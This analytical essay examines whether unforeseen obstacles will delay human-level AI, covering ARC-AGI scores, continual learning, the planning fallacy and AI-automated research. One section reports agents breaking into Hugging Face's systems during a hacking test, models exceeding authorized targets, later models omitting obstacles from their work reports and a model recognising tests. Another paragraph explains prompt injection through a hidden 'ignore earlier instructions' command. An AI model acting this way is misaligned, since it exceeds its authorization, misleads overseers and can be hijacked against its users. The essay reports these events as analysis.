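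Scale alone didn't solve these puzzles. GPT-3 scored zero, and in 2024 GPT-4o still scored only 5 percent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with much more computing. It was a *reasoning model*, which means OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Models without such training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The sceptical essay was right about bigger models of the same kind, but it didn't predict how soon a change in training would fix the weakness.

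Reasoning was also a foreseen obstacle. In 2019, LeCun said that how to make reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning was a big question, and it was specific enough for researchers to know what to work on. Reasoning models are a partial answer. Their method also fits Sutton's lesson, since it is general and improves with more computation.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder set of grid puzzles, many of which require combining several rules. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By late 2025 the best commercial model had reached 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that now runs the tests. A system that repeatedly refined a model's answers had reached 54 percent. A few months later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent. At least two people had solved each puzzle,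 but on average about three-quarters of those who tried a puzzle solved it. The best models therefore probably now do better than a typical person.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version that March. It replaces the still puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for the next two models. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better, by a margin that depends on the *harness*, the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the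 game.

| Test | Launch | Score at or soon after launch | Latest score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | More than 96% | About six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | Five months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Not used at launch | None | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | Not comparable |

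Both ARC-AGI-3 results still stood in late October, when the news site EconoTimes (2026) reported them.

The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6 percent to 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, but made little difference with the Provider Adapter harness, where the score was above 98 percent at both settings.

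*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the harness and notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who built a system for a particular task. That is a good reason to exclude a harness that contains hints about the games, but letting a model keep its own reasoning gives it no hints. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, since Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the other harness as proprietary and closed to rivals. The 99.9 percent score is more relevant to whether exploring an unfamiliar game is still an obstacle.

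An apparent obstacle can come from how a model is tested. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retained reasoning and compaction had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. So the earlier failures in that game came mostly from missing memory and were poor evidence of a missing ability.

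Each version of ARC-AGI exposed a weakness that the previous one had missed, which supports LeCun. But models overcame each new weakness faster than the one before. One explanation is that the remaining gap between people and machines is shrinking. Another is that AI companies have become better at training for whatever the latest test measures, in which case high scores are weaker evidence of ability on other tasks. The tests' designers also select puzzles that people can do and current models can't. They will find such puzzles as long as any exist, whether the remaining gap is large or small.

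### Bottlenecks that were not enough

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the models' successes have revealed how much is missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that researchers keep solving the problems he had thought they needed to solve to reach AGI, such as general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning, yet they still don't have AGI. He defines AGI as the ability to fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs, which is less demanding than LeCun's human-level AI because it leaves out physical work. He says that if somebody had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work.

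His main evidence is how much companies spend on models. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thinks companies would spend trillions on models that could do the same jobs. He rejects the explanation that new technology always takes time to spread, because skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly and a model could read a company's entire message archive in minutes. This is a reasonable argument against blaming the whole delay on slow adoption. It is weaker evidence that models lack any particular ability, because firms may also hold back over security, liability or the cost of checking a model's work.

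Patel suggests that the missing ability is *continual learning*, which means learning from experience on the job without losing earlier skills. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, she has a hundred other small tasks that need judgment, and nobody would build a training program for each of them. Human workers are valuable because they learn such tasks as they go.

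AI companies pay experts to write questions and worked examples for the skills they want models to have. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this to the era of expert systems, except that experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. If the comparison holds, models should do well on the tasks the experts covered and much worse on tasks just outside them, as MYCIN did with cholera.

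Continual learning is a known open problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and found that it had quickly lost the sums it learned first. A network stores everything in the same set of connections, so changing them for a new task can damage its performance on an old one. Researchers have worked on this "catastrophic forgetting" ever since. Patel nevertheless did not foresee the problem in 2020, since by his own account it was not on his list. Other weaknesses may have masked it, because people had no reason to complain that a model learned nothing from a day's office work when it couldn't do the work at all.

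Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026 and to need another five to ten years to reach the human level. Much of the visible progress since then has come from giving models better notes. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model can gain within a game by keeping its earlier reasoning. But notes are not quite what Patel means by continual learning, since an employee who has read a colleague's notes on macrophages may still be bad at recognizing the cells. He also forecasts that in 2030 models will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but still won't be able to do all knowledge work. AI companies' revenue has grown severalfold since he wrote this, so it may reach hundreds of billions a year well before 2030.

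Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, gave Patel a similar account in October 2025. He said that AGI was about a decade away because models lacked continual learning, could not use computers well, and had other weaknesses that would take that long to fix. He also warned about the "march of nines" he had seen in self-driving cars. He expects each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9 percent, to take about the same amount of work. In his five years at Tesla, the team gained two or three nines.

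The arithmetic explains why a good demonstration can be far from a product. Suppose a demonstration works 90 percent of the time after two years, and a useful product needs 99.999 percent. The product needs four more nines, which would take eight more years at two years per nine, although the improvement from 90 to 100 looks small. The calculation resembles Bar-Hillel's 80 percent fallacy. It concerns a problem that is underestimated, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade doesn't depend on obstacles he hasn't thought of.

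Computer use, one of the weaknesses he listed, has improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software with tasks taking about 40 minutes each. Reliability still needs to improve. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, its November model got 62.5 percent right on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would get each one right about 91 percent of the time (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62), a little over one nine of reliability. But some questions are probably much harder than others, so the model may be almost perfectly reliable on many and almost always fail on a few.

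Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) lists 54 as the best score on a test of factual recall that runs from −100 to +100. A higher score on one test doesn't guarantee a more useful model. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but a step back in many forms of usefulness, and he kept working mostly with a rival model. This is one person's experience, but it matches Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

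### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Once models could work for hours on their own, some of them did things nobody had authorized. The best-known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. If the agents were trying to score well on the test, this was *reward hacking*, or specification gaming. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, define it as finding unexpected ways to maximize an objective that technically satisfy the instructions but violate their intention. Reward hacking is a form of LeCun's second way to be stupid, having the wrong objective. The problem was already known in 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues listed it among the concrete problems of AI safety and OpenAI described a program that, instead of finishing a boat race in a game, circled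 endlessly to hit the same targets.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The figures are OpenAI's own, and there are other reasons to be cautious about such a quick repair. Live Science reports that within weeks the company abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already good at recognizing when it was being tested. Its perfect score may therefore reflect how it behaves when it recognizes a test, rather than how it behaves in ordinary use.

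*Prompt injection* is a better candidate for an unforeseen obstacle. In September 2022 programmers showed that they could take over applications built on GPT-3 by hiding a command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, in the text the model was processing. A human secretary would not obey a letter telling her to empty the company's bank account, but a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so it has no certain way to tell which to follow.

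Security engineers already knew of a similar flaw in databases, so somebody might have predicted prompt injection by analogy. But the problem became known only after models had learned to follow instructions, because a model that can't follow instructions can't be hijacked by them. Companies have since reduced the risk without eliminating it. Prompt injection is probably the clearest case of masking in the progress of language models, though it concerns whether people can trust a model with their work more than how capable the model is.

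### When moving the goalposts is fair

People who believe AGI is near often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by adding a new requirement whenever a model meets the old one. Patel admits that the charge is often fair but argues that adding requirements is sometimes justified. He reasons that if Gemini 3 has everything he once thought sufficient for AGI and still can't do half of knowledge work, he was wrong about what was sufficient, and it would be silly to claim that AGI has been achieved.

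A forecaster can make the dispute easier to settle by writing down, before the result is known, which test she means, what score would count as a pass, and whether passing would be enough for human-level AI or only necessary. Lukas Donkers, a designer of ARC-AGI-3, did roughly this in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, months before Astra's result. He said that solving the test would not mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it had not arrived as long as the test remained unsolved. ARC Prize was therefore not changing its standard when it said in September that a near-perfect score was not proof of AGI.

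Someone who called a test sufficient and later adds a requirement has changed their mind. They have learned something if they can name a task that the successful model fails but that they would earlier have expected it to do. Patel, for example, can point to ordinary office work. They are evading the result if they can say only that the model doesn't "really" understand, without describing anything it would do differently if it did.

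A sceptic who proposes only necessary tests of human-level AI, and never a sufficient one, can keep proposing them forever, so she should also say what would make her stop. Chollet gave a good answer in December 2024, saying that people would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, Astra's success on the third set of puzzles matters less than whether anyone can create a fourth set of this kind.

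People can also lower the standard for AGI. The essay on o3's 3 percent score criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen for declaring that o3 was AGI, and warns that people whose forecasts are about to fail can always call the latest model AGI. When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that was AGI. OpenAI has long defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work, so the puzzle scores did not show whether the model met that definition.

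LeCun should also say in advance what would count as an unforeseen obstacle. Otherwise, he can attribute any delay to one.

### Discrete symbols and a noisy world

LeCun does not accept that progress with text is a good test of his view. In a February 2026 speech, reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he said that generative methods work for language because it is discrete but fail for continuous, noisy data. He conceded that language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning, but said that they could not predict the consequences of actions and that no robot could yet do what a cat can do.

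The mathematical part of this reply is sound within limits, as the blurred video predictions showed. But his comparison of data now supports his case less than it did. In 2024 he said that a four-year-old had taken in fifty times as much visual data as there was text to train on. In the 2026 speech he put both at about 10¹⁴ bytes. If that is right, the amount of data can't explain the difference between a child and a language model, so his case has to rest on the kind of data.

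The best answer to LeCun is that a language model may not need to predict continuous data to act in the world. It can describe the situation in symbols, reason about the description, and leave the fine movements to other software. ARC Prize observed Astra doing the first part of this when it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning actions. These rules amount to a world model, which Astra built while playing. However, the games are deterministic and take place on a grid, so they lack the noise that worries LeCun.

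A November 2026 test came closer to his point. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the models broke it at least once, though the researchers had told them it was fragile.

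This is roughly the pattern LeCun would predict, with good results where a map and a plan are enough and bad ones where success depends on contact and friction. But some of the failures may come from the software that connects the model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with a modified version, which also cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts with each version is a small sample, however.

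Systems trained specifically for robots do better still. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, one of a family of robot models built on the Gemini language model, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. This is good evidence that a language model can be a useful starting point for physical work. But at that rate, a robot sorting one part every ten seconds would make a mistake about every four minutes, even though the task is narrow and the factory is designed to be predictable.

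LeCun may well be right that generative models will not master grasping, or that they will take much longer than their makers hope. But he has been describing the difficulty of continuous data since at least 2019, so it would be a known open problem and not one of the unforeseen obstacles he predicts. His reply also weakens premise 3. If data from the physical world is so different that success with text is weak evidence about it, then the new problems that followed that success are also weak evidence about what will happen after machines learn world models.

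## Whether unknown problems delay arrival or only widen the range of dates

Even if LeCun is right that hidden obstacles lie ahead, that could be no reason to expect human-level AI later. There may be shortcuts that nobody can foresee either, and an unexpected discovery might remove a problem that researchers had expected to work on for years, as happened in Go. A participant in an online discussion of AI timelines concluded that ignorance should add probability to early dates as well as late ones, and complained that many people add it only to the late ones. A forecaster whose best guess is 20 years, but who doubts that guess, should give more weight to both 10 years and 40.

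If this symmetry objection is correct, premise 4 fails.

### Widening a forecast and shifting it

Forecasters often use a lognormal distribution for a waiting time. It treats ratios symmetrically, so with a median of 10 years, a wait of less than 5 years is exactly as likely as one of more than 20. A number *σ* sets the spread, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are

10 × e^(−1.28*σ*) and 10 × e^(1.28*σ*)

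The first two rows of the table show what happens when a forecaster doubles *σ* because she realizes how little she knows. In the third, she keeps the original *σ* but adds eight years to every date to allow for two unseen obstacles that take four years each.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *σ* = 0.5 | 5.3 years | 10 years | 19 years | 11.3 years |
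| *σ* = 1.0 | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years | 16.5 years |
| *σ* = 0.5, plus 8 years | 13.3 years | 18 years | 27 years | 19.3 years |

Doubling the spread does not change the median but raises the chance of arrival within five years from 8 to 24 percent. Adding the two obstacles reduces that chance to almost zero. A government deciding whether to prepare now would draw opposite conclusions from the two forecasts, though both come from worry about unknown problems.

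The wider forecast has a later average because an obstacle can add 30 years to a ten-year wait, while a shortcut can't save more than ten. Some disagreements about premise 4 may therefore arise because one person means the average date and another means the median.

The third row also depends on the strong assumptions that both obstacles are certain to exist and that researchers can work on them only one at a time, after solving the known problems. If each obstacle had only a 50 percent chance of existing, the average delay would be four years instead of eight. If four-year shortcuts were just as likely, the average delay would be zero. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence that bad surprises outnumber or outweigh good ones.

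### Fields where most surprises are bad

In the same discussion, the commenter davidconrad replied that he knew unknown problems mostly from civil engineering and from bringing consumer products to market, where they were usually blockers. He conceded that this did not seem true of computer chips or solar panels, where good surprises had been about as common as bad ones, or more so, and asked what makes a field one kind or the other. The objector answered that the planning fallacy applies to building projects and product launches, so davidconrad had noticed a fault in people's forecasts rather than a fact about the world.

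That answer is incomplete because a project's structure also matters. A house needs foundations, walls, wiring and a roof, so the slowest of them determines when anyone can move in. A solar panel, however, becomes cheaper if engineers improve the silicon, the factory or the wiring, even if progress on the others is slow.

Greater uncertainty about each step can move the median arrival date later or earlier, depending on whether human-level AI requires every step or only one of several. Suppose it requires five abilities, each with the forecast in the first row of the table. If the five dates are independent, the median date for having all five is 17.6 years away, although the median for each ability alone is 10. Doubling the spread for each moves the median for all five to 30.9 years. If instead there are five independent routes with the same forecast and any one is enough, the median is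 5.7 years, and doubling the spread lowers it to 3.2.

LeCun's definition of human-level AI makes the first case more likely, since it requires a machine to match humans in every domain where they are good. But the calculation assumes that the abilities arrive independently. If all five came from one general method, as many abilities of language models did, the median would go back to ten years. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible to someone who thinks the remaining problems are separate, as Minsky would have, than to someone who accepts Sutton's bitter lesson.

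Computer chips are also a less encouraging example than they look. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The industry met plenty of obstacles, but they aren't visible in the trend because the industry hired enough people to overcome them on schedule.

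### Forecasts of one's own work

If people were only uncertain about how long their work would take, they would finish early about as often as late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this with 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer phoned each student and asked for three predictions of when they would submit: the most accurate they could make, one assuming everything went as well as possible, and one assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

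| Prediction | Average predicted time | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students who finished took 55.5 days on average, about 64 percent longer than their best estimates. This average understates the delay because it excludes four others who had still not submitted two semesters later. Only four of the 37 finished by their best-case date, and 19 missed their worst-case date. The estimates were clearly skewed toward early dates, and asking for a pessimistic date did not fully correct this.

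The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Someone who knew about the bias could have greatly improved the forecasts by lengthening each one by roughly two-thirds.

The students' theses contained no problem that was new to science, so the experiment shows that people leave too little time even for familiar work, not that hidden obstacles are common. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues removed the bias by having people connect their prediction with how long similar tasks had taken them. They also found that people who neglected this experience tended to blame earlier delays on unusual circumstances, such as a visit from relatives, and so saw no reason to expect another delay. *Backward planning*, a later study, cites work that found the same tendency to underestimate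 how long tasks take across many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

But in the last of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, observers overestimated how long somebody else would take to finish a task. They relied more on that person's past record than people did on their own when predicting for themselves.

The planning fallacy concerns forecasts of one's own projects. A laboratory director who promises human-level AI in three years is like the student with the thesis. LeCun is more like the observer when he predicts that language models will not reach human-level AI, since other people are building them. But when he estimates how long his own approach will take, he is in the student's position, and the bias would give him a reason to lengthen his best case of 5 to 10 years, whatever he thinks about hidden obstacles.

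### Listing the parts of a task

One explanation for the planning fallacy is that people forget some of what a task involves. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people to estimate how long they would need for tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and getting ready for a date. Those who first broke the task into its parts gave longer estimates. Moher's thesis, *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, describes the result as minimizing the planning fallacy.

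Later results are mixed. Huang (2021) randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys, one of which had them break down a to-do list, and found no evidence that this reduced the planning fallacy. In a poster, Carney (2023) reported that listing a task's parts lengthened estimates when the uncertainty came from chance (*aleatory* uncertainty), such as whether a bus will be late, but not when it came from a lack of knowledge.

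Neither result settles much, but Carney's is consistent with the fact that a list can't include an obstacle nobody has identified. Listing helps with parts of the task that a person knows about but would otherwise neglect, such as buying wrapping paper. If forecasters still finish late after making a careful list, the remaining delay is some evidence of unforeseen obstacles, though it could also come from misjudging the parts they listed.

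Katja Grace's 2016 survey of AI researchers seems to show the listing effect on a much larger scale. As Alexander recounts, she asked about human-level AI in two ways. When she asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061 (45 years away). When she asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2138 (122 years away).

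These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. But the question about all occupations came at the end of a series about particular ones, which may have made respondents notice how many difficult jobs there are. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group of researchers the same questions and still found a gap of 69 years, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

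Alexander's simpler explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. Many specialized in computer vision or robotics and might never have thought about the question in those terms. Both explanations may be partly true. Either way, changing the wording moved the median by far more than the roughly ten years LeCun adds for an unforeseen obstacle, so an average of expert opinion can't show whether ten is the right number.

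It is also unclear which answer was better. Longer estimates were more accurate in Kruger and Evans's experiments because people had underestimated the time they needed. If the 2061 forecast was already too late, thinking about occupations made the answer less accurate.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman accepted that planners underestimate the difficulties of a project, but thought they usually also underestimate their own ability to overcome them, so the two mistakes roughly cancel. He called this the principle of the *hiding hand*. One of his favourite examples, in his 1967 book *Development Projects Observed*, was the Karnaphuli paper mill in Pakistan. The mill made its pulp from the region's bamboo, which flowered and then died, as it does only once in several decades. The managers found other supplies, including bamboo from villages across the region, and began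 research on faster-growing plants to replace it. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill.

This is a version of the symmetry objection that proposes a mechanism. Hirschman based it on 11 projects. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested it on 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries, from 1927 to 2013. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects that cost more than planned should usually bring benefits that exceed the plan by even more. They measured costs by inflation-adjusted construction costs and benefits by first-year use, such as passenger numbers on a new railway.

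On average, the projects cost 39 percent more than estimated and their benefits were 10 percent lower. Railways cost 40 percent more and carried 34 percent fewer passengers than estimated. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had both cost and benefit figures for 327 projects. In 78 percent of these, the hiding hand was "malevolent", meaning that unexpected benefits did not make up for the hidden costs. Hirschman's happier version, in which they did, applied to the other 22 percent. These included the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45 percent more than planned but attracted 90 percent more use.

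Planners also did not learn much. Among projects whose opening date was known, cost overruns did not change significantly over more than eighty years, and the shortfall in benefits grew by about half a percentage point a year. When critics objected, Flyvbjerg (2018) agreed in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that Hirschman's pattern exists but maintained that it is not typical.

These data are strong evidence that errors in large projects are one-sided, but weaker evidence about hidden technical problems. A shortage of railway passengers isn't an engineering problem, and first-year use is a poor measure of ingenuity that takes longer to show results. However, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that projects with a weak first year tended to stay weak. They also think that some planners deliberately understated costs to win approval. Even if cost estimates are accurate on average, a government that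 picks the cheapest-looking proposal will tend to pick one with an underestimate.

AI companies also compete for money, so their promises deserve the same suspicion. Independent forecasters have less reason to exaggerate, and they are not choosing which project to fund.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report an exception that is closer to AI research. Regulations in the United States have sometimes cost less than officials expected, because companies invented cheaper ways to comply. Bad surprises about regulatory costs were only about as common as good ones. A company facing a pollution limit can choose among several methods and drop the expensive ones, but a government that has dug half a tunnel has to finish it. AI researchers can usually switch methods too, though a laboratory that has spent billions on one approach may be slow to leave it.

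### When experts expected AI too late

Unlike the thesis students, recent forecasters of AI progress have often overestimated how long it would take. Grace's 2022 survey closed three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Alexander, judges later decided that ChatGPT had reached five of the survey's milestones, which the researchers surveyed had expected to take four, five, five, nine and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for some achievements that had already happened. A program had beaten leading professional poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027.

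The researchers may not have been estimating the difficulty of each problem. Between 2016 and 2022, their median date for a typical milestone moved three years later, although AI had advanced quickly. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem that is hard but not impossible, and give nearly the same number whenever they are asked. Such forecasts will be too late when progress is fast and too early when it is slow, and they are weak evidence about obstacles, known or unknown.

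Progress in AI has surprised professional forecasters too. If Anyone Builds It's web page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, gives several examples. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. In 2021, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI would arrive in 2049. Its prediction moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023.

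The result of the mathematics forecast is known, so it at least shows that the superforecasters were badly surprised. The Metaculus dates could not yet be checked, because general AI had not arrived by 2023 and the 2049 forecast could still have turned out to be the most accurate of the three. They show that people changed their minds in one direction, but not whether they were right to do so. The web page is also a selection of surprises that support its argument, much as Keenable's list of missed deadlines is a selection of the opposite kind.

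Even with these qualifications, the record makes it hard to justify routinely adding years to forecasts for hidden problems. The experts surprised in 2022 presumably knew about the limits of language models and probably allowed for difficulties that did not appear. Adding ten years for unforeseen obstacles would have made their forecasts worse.

Students and railway planners are too optimistic while these experts were too pessimistic, perhaps partly because the students and planners were predicting their own work and most of the surveyed experts were predicting other researchers' work. The observers in Buehler and colleagues' study also predicted dates that were too late. But they were predicting when one person would finish an everyday task, and they had limited information, so the comparison is only suggestive.

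Premise 4 is thus a sensible correction for someone who adds up the work remaining on a plan, because such plans have a well-documented bias toward early dates. For someone who extrapolates a measured trend, such as METR's time horizons, not knowing what the next problem will be is mainly a reason to widen the range of dates, unless she has evidence that the problems ahead are worse than those already overcome.

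### When AI does the research

A hidden obstacle might also cost less time than it would have in the past, because AI systems can do part of the work of removing it. If the obstacle would take *T* years without AI, and AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the time needed is

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If an obstacle would take ten years to overcome without AI, and AI can do half of the work five times faster, it takes six years, because the half AI can't speed up still takes five years and the other half takes one. Making the AI infinitely fast would save only one more year. Raising the share of work it can speed up from 50 to 75 percent would save two, so in this example it helps more to broaden what AI can do than to make it faster.

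Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and given no help with the rest, a ten-year project would still have taken 7.4 years. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the time saved could be larger.

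OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

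Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are what one would expect if AI is speeding up running experiments more than choosing or interpreting them.

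Noticing an unforeseen obstacle depends on that second kind of work. Bar-Hillel had been surveying machine translation for nine years when he published the argument about world knowledge, and more programs would not necessarily have led him to it sooner. But a masked problem should appear sooner if AI helps researchers fix the failures that hide it. AI could therefore help researchers discover an obstacle earlier without making it any easier to overcome.

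### Whether research can keep speeding up

The formula assumes that the AI doing the research doesn't improve while it works. If it does, each improvement could speed up the next, and the AI might quickly overcome even a very large obstacle. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power.

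Their model is a loop. Research improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. Better efficiency leads to more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. The strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

1. The return to research, or how much faster efficiency grows when research effort grows faster.
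2. How much research effort increases when models become more capable.
3. How much more capable models become when efficiency improves.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates on its own. If it is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress would eventually slow without more people or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents came into use, so they conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way. But they think the figure has been rising, and they do not rule it out in the near future.

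A loop can fall short of this threshold and still shorten the delay considerably. The estimate is about 60% of what the threshold requires. If the other parts of the loop stayed constant and people and computing kept growing as before, a first improvement of 1 would lead to another of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, but this calculation doesn't give the time needed to reach that rate.

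The 9 percent figure is uncertain, partly because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, the research organization where Cunningham works, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are much better now, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save. The return to research is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and the higher figure would roughly double the estimated return.

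Diminishing returns work against the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Studies of agriculture, computer chips and other industries have found that steady progress requires an ever larger research effort, because the easier ideas come first. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this also holds for AI algorithms, leaving aside AI's own contribution to the research. In their model, even fully automated research can run into diminishing returns, so it might not lead to the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 was certain once a machine could design machines better than people can.

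AI systems may also lack the judgment to choose good experiments, and the experiments need computing power that better ideas can only partly replace. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding computing power might then lead to longer waits to run experiments.

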